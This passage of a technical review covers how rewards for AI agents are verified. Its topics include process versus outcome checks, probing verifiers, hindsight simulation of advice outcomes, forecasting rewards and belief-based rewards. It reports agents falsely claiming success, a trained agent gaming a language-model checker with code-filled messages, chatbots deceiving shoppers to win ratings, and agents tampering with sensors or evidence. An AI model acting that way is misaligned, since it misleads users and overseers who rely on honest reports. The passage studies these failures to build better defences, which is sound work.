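| WebVoyager, original model | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, original model | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, same model as Universal Verifier | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
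| WebJudge, same model as Universal Verifier | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With a stronger model, the older judges rejected more failures but also more successes, so the Universal Verifier's design seems to matter as well as its model.

Its own figures need some caution. The team refined the verifier on the in-house runs, so the 1% is probably flattering. On the other set, the outside annotators saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning before settling on their final labels. The verifier accepted 5% of the runs they had first labeled failures and rejected 62% of those they had first labeled successes. After seeing its output, they changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. They may have deferred to a detailed explanation, but one annotator's comments suggest that people had overlooked real errors. That annotator had at first trusted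 an agent's search for the cheapest car because the filters were right, and had missed a cheaper car in the results.

### When the environment blocks the agent

The Universal Verifier labels execution and outcome separately. The execution label, called the process score, is the share of available points that the run earns on the criteria that apply. Some criteria are conditional. If the user asks for the price of a window seat on a certain flight, the criterion for reporting the price applies only if the flight exists. The two labels should differ when something outside the agent's control blocks the task, such as a login wall, a sold-out product or the locked calendar event from the earlier example. An agent that tries to move the budget review and reports that the event is locked gets full process credit, but the outcome is labeled a failure.

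Using only the outcome check or only process credit would teach the agent something undesirable. If a second attempt meets the same lock and replies "Done!", an accurate outcome check gives both attempts 0, so Ψ is zero and training doesn't favour the honest report. If the check sometimes scores "Done!" as a success, training favours the lie. With process credit alone, a well-handled failure would earn as much as moving the meeting, so the agent would have little reason to look for a permitted way round the lock. With both signals, an agent that finds another route and delivers what the user wanted gets credit for process and outcome. One that gives up after a single failed attempt loses process points, because giving up was within its control.

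The process score also avoids penalizing an agent twice for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to find the member with the longest surname across two boy bands and report his net worth. It wrongly chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

On Microsoft's WebTailBench tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 passed 63.5% of runs when judged on process and 39.9% when judged on outcome. Process is harder to judge consistently. Pairs of human annotators agreed on the outcome in about 80% of cases and on the process in 73%.

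### Scripts that query the application

A script can read the stored result directly. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, built checkers of this kind for 33 desktop applications, with language models doing most of the work. They proceeded in four steps:

1. For each application, a coding agent lists what a program can inspect and writes commands that read it. For a browser it may use the debugging interface, for settings a database, and for a document the saved file.
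2. The coding agent tests these commands on the live application, using cases that should pass and cases that should fail.
3. A generator proposes realistic tasks, keeps those whose results the commands can check, and attaches about seven checks to each.
4. After the agent being judged has stopped, the system saves any open work where necessary and runs the checks on the final state.

The reward is the share of checks that pass:

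$$R = \frac{N_{\text{pass}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The scripts' verdicts matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 runs. Those of a language model that read the agent's actions and could call up screenshots matched on 95. The model tended to miss errors that look small on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

The scripts needed debugging to reach that level. Wei and colleagues had a strong agent attempt 450 fairly simple tasks and compared each script's verdict with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the script was wrong on 76 of them. An automated loop, which could edit the script but not the recorded result, fixed 68 of those 76 scripts. The scripts' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. This method can't find mistakes that the script and the language model share.

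Partial credit for a near miss gives training more information than a zero would, but it also rewards unfinished work. GPT-5.4 fully completed 68.3% of the tasks but earned an average reward of 88.4%. If one of a calendar task's four checks was that the event's title hadn't changed, an agent that did nothing would earn 0.25 for that check.

Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, cite an airline benchmark on which an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks because the checker accepts empty responses. They blame such faults on writing the instruction, starting data, reference solution and checker separately, which results in four descriptions of slightly different tasks. Their method generates all four from one specification.

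A domain expert and an engineer write a business process as a set of decisions, rules and an objective, for example filling a set of orders by their deadlines at the lowest cost. A solver then either finds a provably best solution or rejects the task as infeasible. Four separate programs use the solved specification to write the instruction, fill the company's database, enter the reference solution and write the checker. Rana and Ivanov used this method to make 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks.

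The checker reads the final database and accepts any plan that follows the rules and matches the best possible result. If two suppliers offer the same price and delivery time, the agent can use either. Following the rules counts for 25% of the reward, the quality of the plan for 60%, and linking new records to the orders they serve for 15%. An agent that breaks any explicit rule gets at most partial credit for the rules and nothing for the other two parts.

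Two tests catch many faults before any agent runs: doing nothing should earn zero, and entering the reference solution should earn full marks. All 300 tasks passed both. Rana and Ivanov also searched 16,159 trials for runs that satisfied the checker's rules and beat the proven optimum, which would reveal a flaw in the checker or the specification. They found none. However, this search can't detect a bad plan that the checker wrongly accepts if the plan doesn't beat the optimum. And if the expert forgets a business rule, the instruction, solution and checker will be consistent with each other but all lack that rule.

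*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a Meta benchmark set in a simulated phone, uses a verifier that checks the changes an agent makes along the way. The agent can read any amount of information, but each action that changes something, such as sending an email, must match one that human annotators specified. The verifier also checks the timing of these actions and any required order. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model compares flexible content such as the text of a message. On 450 labelled runs, 99% of those the verifier accepted were real successes, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language-model judge alone.

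When Meta researchers trained an agent against an early version of the verifier, the agent learned to exploit the flexible comparison, the one part that used a language model's judgment rather than exact rules. It filled text fields with increasingly complicated code where an ordinary message belonged, and the language model accepted it. The researchers then added a check on whether the text's style suited its purpose.

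### Checking without the agent's account

A general-purpose checker could avoid the work of writing checks for every application. *StateAct* uses a separate checker that needs no task-specific checks and never sees the agent's account of what it did. The checker can read files, databases and web pages but can't edit anything, and it can send the agent back to work up to three times. In one case, a downloaded file contained all 14 events that belonged in a calendar, but the checker opened the calendar's own data store and found only eight.

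The checker was much worse at finding wrong contents. On a benchmark of 108 long tasks, 105 attempts reached the checker. It passed 28 of the 29 that fully succeeded, but also 68 of the 76 that didn't. *StateAct* attributes only 14 of the agent's failures to weak checking or a result in the wrong place. Most of the rest were reasoning errors, where the agent took a wrong value from its sources or misread the instruction. The checker, working from the same sources, tended to make the same mistake and confirm the result.

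Withholding the agent's account removes one source of bias but doesn't give the checker the right answer. The check still helps while an agent is working, since the full success rate was 26.9% with it and 23.1% without. It would be a poor training reward, because 68 of its 96 passes (71%) went to imperfect work.

### Probing the machine before ruling

A judge can also choose what to inspect as it goes, and report when it can't reach a verdict. Two papers from October 2026 describe such judges, both named VeriCUA. Sun and colleagues, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, prompt an existing model and apply strict rules to its evidence. In *VeriCUA* (2026), Wang, Lu and colleagues, mostly from Chinese universities, train a small model to choose its checks.

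The Google verifier inspects the machine before it writes its requirements. To check whether an agent saved a note, for example, it first finds where the app keeps notes. It then runs checks one at a time, such as taking a screenshot, reading a file or querying a database, and chooses each one based on earlier results. It can call only a fixed set of read-only commands.

The verifier applies fixed rules to its findings to reach a verdict. It can use the agent's statement that it saved the note to decide where to look, but not as proof that the note exists. The verifier can confirm a requirement from one reading of stored data, but to reject it, it needs two separate checks that both indicate the requirement wasn't met. Otherwise the requirement stays unknown. The run succeeds if the verifier confirms every mandatory requirement and fails if it rejects any of them. If it rejects none but some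 remain unknown, the verifier abstains.

Sun and colleagues compared this with a judge that sees the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a script that a model writes for each task and runs once. They used OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and took each benchmark's official checker as the truth. Alongside the false-positive rate, they report recall, the share of successes that a judge accepts. If half of all runs succeed, the share of rewarded runs that are failures is

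$$\frac{\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate} + \text{recall}}$$

| Tasks | Judge | False-positive rate | Recall | Failures among rewarded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 27.9% | 75.0% | 27% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 25.9% | 78.1% | 25% |
| OSWorld | Probing verifier | 13.9% | 71.3% | 16% |
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 15.4% | 69.7% | 18% |
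| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 16.9% | 84.8% | 17% |
| AndroidWorld | Probing verifier | 7.7% | 87.9% | 8% |

The probing verifier roughly halves the false-positive rate, but the last column depends heavily on the agent's success rate. If only one OSWorld run in ten succeeds, as may happen early in training, about 64% of the runs that the probing verifier rewards are failures, compared with 77% for the screenshot judge.

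Unlike the tested scripts of Wei and colleagues, the generated scripts did little better than screenshots. They often checked the wrong place, especially in unfamiliar software. On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific applications, they accepted 21.7% of failures, compared with 5.4% for the probing verifier.

Some of the probing verifier's advantage comes from abstaining. It reached a verdict on 78% of the OSWorld runs, and 88.7% of those verdicts were correct. Abstentions count as rejections in the table, which lowers recall but can't add false positives. A developer could instead leave the undecided runs out of training, so that the agent isn't penalised for work the verifier couldn't judge. The verifier abstained less often when it could query files and databases. On AndroidWorld, these queries raised the share of cases it decided from 45%, with access to the interface alone, to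 82%, without adding false positives.

The official checkers make mistakes too. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of their verifier's 28 false positives on OSWorld were runs that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures. The verifier's real false-positive rate there would then be closer to 5% or 6%. The other judges' rates may also be too high for the same reason, so this correction doesn't show that the verifier's lead is larger than it appears in the table.

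The other VeriCUA divides the work between a judge and a probe. The judge lists what has to be true for the task to have succeeded, then uses the recorded actions and screenshots to mark each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If it can't decide, it sends the unresolved items to the probe, a separate model that clicks through the live interface and returns what it finds. The judge can call the probe at most twice.

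A well-chosen check can greatly reduce how much a judge has to inspect. If every slide in a presentation needs notes, finding one slide without them is enough to show that the requirement isn't met. A prompted GPT-5.4 judge requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict, while the trained judge had the probe look for a slide with no notes.

Wang and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning against the benchmark's checker. The judge gets a higher reward for a correct verdict if it didn't need the probe, and a larger penalty for a wrong verdict if it never used the probe. It gets the lowest reward when it fails to reach a verdict. The judge has only one attempt at each final state, because probing can change the state and rerunning the agent may not reproduce it. The probe is instructed not to complete or repair the agent's work, which is a weaker safeguard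 than the Google verifier's read-only commands.

On OSWorld, training raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the official checker from 73.7% to 82.0%, about level with prompted GPT-5.4 at 81.9%. Across desktop, phone and web tasks, the trained judge averaged 74.1%, while prompted judges, from a 4-billion-parameter model up to GPT-5.4, averaged between 68% and 70%. On the web tasks alone, the trained judge reached only 62.8%.

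Wang and colleagues also used the judge as the reward for training an agent. Before training, the agent solved 43.9% of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts. This rose to 45.7% with rewards from the prompted judge and 47.1% with rewards from the trained judge. The two results differ by only four tasks, so this is modest evidence that a better judge produces a better agent.

### What the state leaves out

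Checks cover only what somebody thought to include. If an agent moves the budget review correctly but also deletes a lunch appointment, the agent still gets full marks from a query that checks only the review. In one of Microsoft's examples, the user asked for a comparison of delivery times at two shops, and the agent also put the product in the shopping cart. The Universal Verifier therefore makes a separate pass over every run to look for lasting changes the user didn't ask for. It found few on the web benchmarks, at most about two per hundred runs, but an unwanted purchase can do more harm than an incomplete answer.

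A checker can also compare the state before and after the run. Rana and Ivanov include unrelated company records in their tasks, and their checker tests whether the agent left them alone. Gaia2 counts the agent's changes, so an extra email makes a run fail even if nobody foresaw it. This may also fail an agent that reaches the right result through different changes. A comparison covers only the data the developer chose to record, and it is reliable only if the agent hasn't deliberately altered the state to mislead the checker.

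Some goals can be checked on screen but are hard to check from stored data. A drawing program's file may list two boxes and an arrow without showing whether the arrow appears to connect them. Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with at least one requirement of this kind and left them out of their benchmark. For such tasks, a judge that looks at the screen is the better choice, even though it misses hidden state.

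The outcomes of other goals aren't recorded on the machine at all. Rana and Ivanov exclude negotiation, persuasion and work that depends on a manager's tacit judgment, because the database doesn't record whether they went well. A sales system can show that an agent sent a customer an offer, but not that the customer found it fair. When a user asks for advice, the agent may not change any application, and the result depends on what the user does next.

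## Judging advice by its consequences

Advice does good or harm only through what the user does with it. If a chatbot recommends a television, the customer still has to buy it and find out whether it does what she wanted. A rating at the end of the conversation comes before that, so it can reflect only how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation.

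People do revise such ratings. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, gave eight people a browser extension that prompted them to rate chatbot conversations straight away and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations that were rated twice, and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. The sample is tiny and consists mostly of homework questions, and a related email doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice.

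Waiting for the real outcome is often impractical. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late and depend on many other things, while many historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a decisive answer. Better information also doesn't guarantee a better decision. In the theoretical model in *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a user may stop checking for herself before the advice is accurate enough to replace her own checking.

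### Foresight value and hindsight value

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which simulates what happens after the advice and shows the result to the evaluator before asking for feedback. To explain why this should help, they define two ways to value the user's position at the end of a conversation.

Let z be the user's state of mind at that point, including what she now believes, and let s be the state of the world, such as whether a certain television has 8K resolution. EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect from then on. Her state of mind determines what she does, and the world determines how it turns out. The *foresight value* averages over her own beliefs b about the world:

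$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The *hindsight value* averages over the predictions of a world model W, a separate model of how things are and what will happen:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The user's state of mind still affects the hindsight value, because it determines what she buys, but it no longer affects the prediction of whether the purchase works out. This holds only if the world model's prediction doesn't depend on what the assistant said. When the world model is a language model, the developer can arrange this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

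Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and none of the three on sale has 8K. If the chatbot tells her so, she leaves and her utility is 0. If it falsely says that one of them has 8K, she buys it and her utility is −1. When she buys it, she is 95% sure that it is the right television, which would give her a utility of 1, so she forecasts a utility of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth under foresight (0.90 against 0) but lower under accurate hindsight (−1 against 0).

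The world model can be somewhat wrong without changing this ranking. If it gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K, the lie is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the truth still scores higher. If it gives a 70% chance, the lie is worth 0.4 and training favours it. The chatbot can't raise this estimate by making its claims more persuasive, but it still learns to recommend the wrong television.

Liang and colleagues also prove that longer simulations bring the feedback closer to the ideal. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward per step varies within a range Δ, stopping after N steps changes the comparison between two policies by at most

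$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.9 and Δ at 1, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It doesn't include any error from simulating the wrong events, only the error from stopping too early.

### A shop with hidden product details

The main experiment simulates a shop. Each scenario offers three products from one of ten categories. Every product has a price and eight features, and the description may leave a feature unspecified. The chatbot sees all the details. The customer knows what she needs but has to ask which products have it.

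Training works as follows:

1. A language model playing the customer talks to the chatbot, then chooses product A, B, C or none.
2. The world model supplies the outcome. Under "partial hindsight" the customer gets limited information, such as whether the product she bought meets her requirement. Under "oracle hindsight" she gets the full set.
3. The simulated customer compares her experiences with two shops' chatbots and says which service she preferred.
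4. These preferences train the chatbot, either through a reward model or by direct preference optimisation.

Standard RLHF, the baseline, skips the second step. Liang and colleagues repeated the exercise with restaurant recommendations and online courses, collecting 11,000 preference pairs for each task and using 10,000 of them for training. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the main runs, the larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the customer and the world.

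They measured the result by a utility that the customer's rating can't influence:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if she buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks what she needs} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price she paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B trained with a reward model. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

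| Feedback used in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, Llama-3.1-70B as world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings, but its customers would have been better off buying nothing. The small world model predicted outcomes less accurately than the large one, but the chatbot trained with it did nearly as well as the one trained with the large model.

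Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and read replies that the model had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and chose to keep or return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

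| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Partial hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1–5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, 1–5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Those ratings correlated with true utility for the RLHS version, but the correlation wasn't significant for the RLHF version.

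The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. One test in the TrustLLM benchmark measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, with lower scores being better. Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after RLHF on the shopping task and 0.667 after RLHS. Liang and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures. Average accuracy on the benchmark's hallucination tests changed more, from 0.44 to 0.43 with RLHF and 0.50 with RLHS. This pattern is plausible, since the shopping task penalizes false claims about products but gives the chatbot few chances to agree with a customer's opinions.

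### What the shop leaves out

The experiment demonstrates hindsight simulation where developers need it least, because every question in the shop has a known right answer. A developer with a complete table of products could compute U directly and train on that, which would be ordinary outcome verification. No such table exists for a question like whether to leave a job.

A language model also stood in for the customers during training. To check this, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 tries. Both the people and the model also had one fixed requirement to satisfy, which makes a customer much easier to imitate.

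Partial hindsight can also miss deception about products the customer didn't buy. In one scenario, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B had them for $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that only A qualified. She bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so nothing in the simulated outcome counted against the advice. She never learned that the cheaper machine had them too. This is deceptive inflation again, but the hidden fact is about the product she didn't buy. Oracle hindsight would reveal that fact, but real customers rarely find out about everything they passed over.

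Immediate feedback may also be unusually harmful in shopping. *Machine Bullshit* found that RLHF raised paltering by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6% on its Marketplace benchmark. On its two other benchmarks, no kind of misleading language rose by more than about 10%.

No outside team seems to have published a replication of RLHS. The closest independent evidence, from work on simulated users in ordinary conversations, gives reason for caution.

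### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A reply can also affect how the rest of the conversation goes. If a user asks for help with an article and the assistant immediately writes 800 words in the wrong tone, a judge of that single reply may like it better than a question about tone. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by the conversations that could follow it. For a reply m after history h, with user goal g, the reward is

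$$MR(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

where f is a simulated continuation and R* scores the whole conversation. R* adds up three things: how well the final product matches a reference solution, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and a language model's rating of the interaction. GPT-4o-mini played the user. Simulating two further turns gave a good balance of benefit and cost.

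In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply guessed at the details and gave code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other asked which method the user preferred. A judge rating immediate helpfulness chose the code, but the conversation-level reward was much higher for the question.

Across document editing, coding and maths, the trained Llama-3.1-8B beat the best baseline by an average relative gain of 18.5% on task performance and 46.3% on interactivity. Some of the absolute gains are modest, such as the rise in maths accuracy from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. The model also learned to ask too often. On a separate test, it answered 72% of clear questions without asking for clarification, down from 90%, though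 it did ask about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%.

This reward lacks part of the protection in RLHS. The simulated user responds to the assistant's reply, so the assistant can influence the evidence as well as the conversation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with a model's errors and that a policy can learn to exploit this. In *CollabLLM*, the reference solution limits the damage because the assistant cannot change it, but advice seldom comes with one.

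Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the simulated user matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges and algorithm, varying only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model, fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks, following the *CollabLLM* protocol.

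People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator in 58.1%. This difference was not visible in the rewards during training. Both trained assistants scored between 88 and 89 out of 100 when tested with the role-player, but when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the one trained with the role-player scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5.

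Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant gain, whereas a larger fine-tuned simulator did help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants, also found that more capable models weren't necessarily more faithful simulators. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real ones. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), agents trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user earned higher rewards but coped worse with other users.

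These results don't overturn *CollabLLM*, which also used a role-player and did improve people's experience. *CollabLLM* started from a different model, and its reference solutions may have kept the reward accurate, whereas Suh and colleagues relied on judges alone. But the results do weaken the case for extending RLHS to open-ended advice with an off-the-shelf model as the user. In RLHS, the simulated user only had to choose among four options, which is about the easiest behavior to simulate.

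Purpose-built simulators are improving. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a 9-billion-parameter simulator beat those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, under all nine user models held out of training. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator rates its own satisfaction, and training on these ratings produced better assistants than training with an external judge, with less computing. However, both comparisons scored the assistants without real users, and the role-player's apparent gains disappeared when real users were involved.

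### Training on events that really happened

Forecasting doesn't require simulation, because a model gives the probability that an event will occur and we eventually learn whether it did. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model with the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the long run, a forecaster gets the highest score by stating the probabilities she actually believes.

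Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the model's combined forecast from seven samples had an average Brier loss of 0.190, where lower is better. Before this training, the model scored 0.215. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 past events, hiding news from after each forecast date. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier loss fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and how often events occur, halved. A separate language model used later news to decide whether each event had happened, without seeing the forecasts. This meets the independence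 condition of RLHS with real events instead of simulated ones. The judging model's mistakes add noise, but the forecaster can't cause them.

Noise still makes learning harder, because a good forecast can lose to a bad one. Take an event with a true probability of 70%.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

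The overconfident forecast scores higher seven times out of ten, but it falls much further behind when it scores lower, so training still favours the better forecast on average. However, a common version of the training algorithm subtracts the question's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the spread (standard deviation) of those scores. With one attempt of each kind, the higher score always becomes +1 and the lower one −1. The overconfident forecast then averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the model toward certainty.

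The 2025 experiments show this effect. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the figure was 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for nonsense and missing explanations, and they trained the model on each question only once, because on a second pass it could rely on a memorized outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping training early when forecasts drift toward the extremes.

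Luck also makes it hard to tell which reasoning deserves credit. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise that outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) favours scoring the research process with rubrics, because a forecast may be right by luck or wrong despite good evidence. Rubrics give quicker and less noisy feedback, but they bring back a judge, and the policy may learn to raise that judge's scores without improving its research.

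Waiting for outcomes slows training and can also lose data. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model answers questions each evening about the next day's events. The system stores the model's work and fills in the rewards a day later. Over eight days of training, accuracy and calibration generally improved for three small models. But over five days of observation, the system couldn't retrieve an average of 35.65% of outcomes on schedule, because sources published late or events were rescheduled, and it discarded those questions. The paper leaves longer delays as an open problem. The results of much advice take months or years to appear, and by then training may have changed the model many times.

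Testing forecasts on past events removes the wait for outcomes, but this doesn't work for advice. A forecast usually doesn't affect the event, so one outcome can be used to score any number of different forecasts. Advice is meant to change what happens, so old records can't be used to score a recommendation that nobody received. Similarly, if a user takes a job on a chatbot's recommendation, nobody observes how she would have fared if she had turned it down.

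A developer could give different advice to different people and compare their outcomes, but outcomes are noisy, so the groups must be large. If one recommendation works out for 60% of people and another for 50%, a standard trial needs almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That trial would compare only two pieces of advice, and a training run makes many thousands of such comparisons. A simulator can run both choices for the same person in minutes, but any errors in how it models jobs will affect the advice.

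## When the evidence can be tampered with: rewards based on beliefs

Unlike a chatbot that forecasts tomorrow's news, an agent that works on a computer or in a building can often change the evidence its judge will see. Probing verifiers make tampering harder by checking more of the machine, but they still rely on files and readings that the agent may be able to alter. An older idea is to compute the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that has covered a camera usually has enough information to know that the camera is covered, so its beliefs may be more accurate than the picture.

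### Fake diamonds

In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, an observation O(S; Θ) depends on the world state S and on Θ, the channel through which the state shows up. When the reward depends on the observation, an action can raise it by two routes:

action → S → O → reward

action → Θ → O → reward

The agent does the task by the first route and games the sensor by the second. Everitt and colleagues draw such routes as diagrams and use them to rule out incentives. An agent has an incentive to influence a variable only if a route from its actions to its reward passes through that variable, and even then it may not have one.

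Everitt and colleagues give the example of a small gridworld in which an agent pushes diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to its view. They compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens, because they stay in view wherever the agent goes. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear, so it earns the most by collecting four and then walking to the goal area.

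The agent and the reward function share this camera, so the agent loses useful information when it covers the lens. That weakens its incentive to cover it. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could cover that one and keep its own view clear.

A reward function can also take as input the whole history of actions and observations, including any visits to the special tile. Everitt and colleagues show that some history-based reward function avoids the problem whenever a deterministic policy can reliably do the task. This function rewards the agent for as long as its actions have exactly matched that policy. In the gridworld, that means one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. But a developer who knew the right moves could program them directly. A useful reward function must reward success by routes that nobody planned, which requires inferring from the history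 where the diamonds really are.

### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed leaving that inference to the agent. He was responding to the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Ring and Orseau, who invented the box, had argued that an ordinary reward-maximising agent would use it. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward for honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Hibbard's summary of the argument, using the box is worth at least p and leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The box is therefore the better choice when

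$$p > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest work earns 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. An agent that explores and finds the box will soon be surer than that.

Hibbard computes the utility in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then averages the utility over the hidden states z that the model considers possible:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

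The formula closely resembles the one for the human judge of the installation log, who also averages value over what might have happened. The judge's beliefs depend only on the log, while the agent's also depend on its own actions. Suppose the gridworld agent has four fake diamonds on its lens and thinks there is a 2% chance that the one real diamond is in the goal area. A reward based on the picture could be as high as 4, but a reward based on the agent's belief is 0.02. If the agent pushes the real diamond into the goal area and is 95% sure that it is there, the belief-based reward is 0.95.

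Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He judges how well they are doing from that belief. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them.

The proposal is difficult to put into practice because the designer has to define the goal before the agent has learned its model of the world. The designer might define a diamond with descriptions and pictures, for example, and then has to hope that something in the learned model matches them. Hibbard supports his claim with two worked examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general.

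### When the incentive disappears

Everitt and colleagues work out more general conditions under which belief-based rewards remove the incentive to game the sensors.

1. The reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by entering a belief state that the reward function misreads.
2. The history must reveal whether the task is making progress, because a belief can't contain information that the history lacks. A model trained to predict observations also has no reason to keep track of a fact that never affects any of them. In the gridworld, the agent can clear its lens, after which the view depends on the real diamonds again. Tracking the real diamonds therefore helps the model predict what it will see.
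3. The predictive model must be private, meaning that nothing in the environment responds to it directly. If operators read the agent's beliefs and act on them, the agent could influence the world by changing its beliefs, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

The analysis also treats the reward function as fixed. Keeping the agent from rewriting the reward function's code is a separate problem.

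Even an accurate belief can earn the wrong reward if the developer retrains the predictive model. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a 90% belief that the world is in one state rather than another. One model may store this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model may store it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward is the first number, which originally stood for the probability that the diamond is in the goal area, retraining would reduce it from 0.9 to 0.1 even though the belief is the same.

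| What the agent believes | Stored before retraining | Reward | Stored after retraining | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the diamond is in the goal area | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 90% sure it is not | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

Nothing in the grid has changed, but the agent now earns more by keeping the diamond out.

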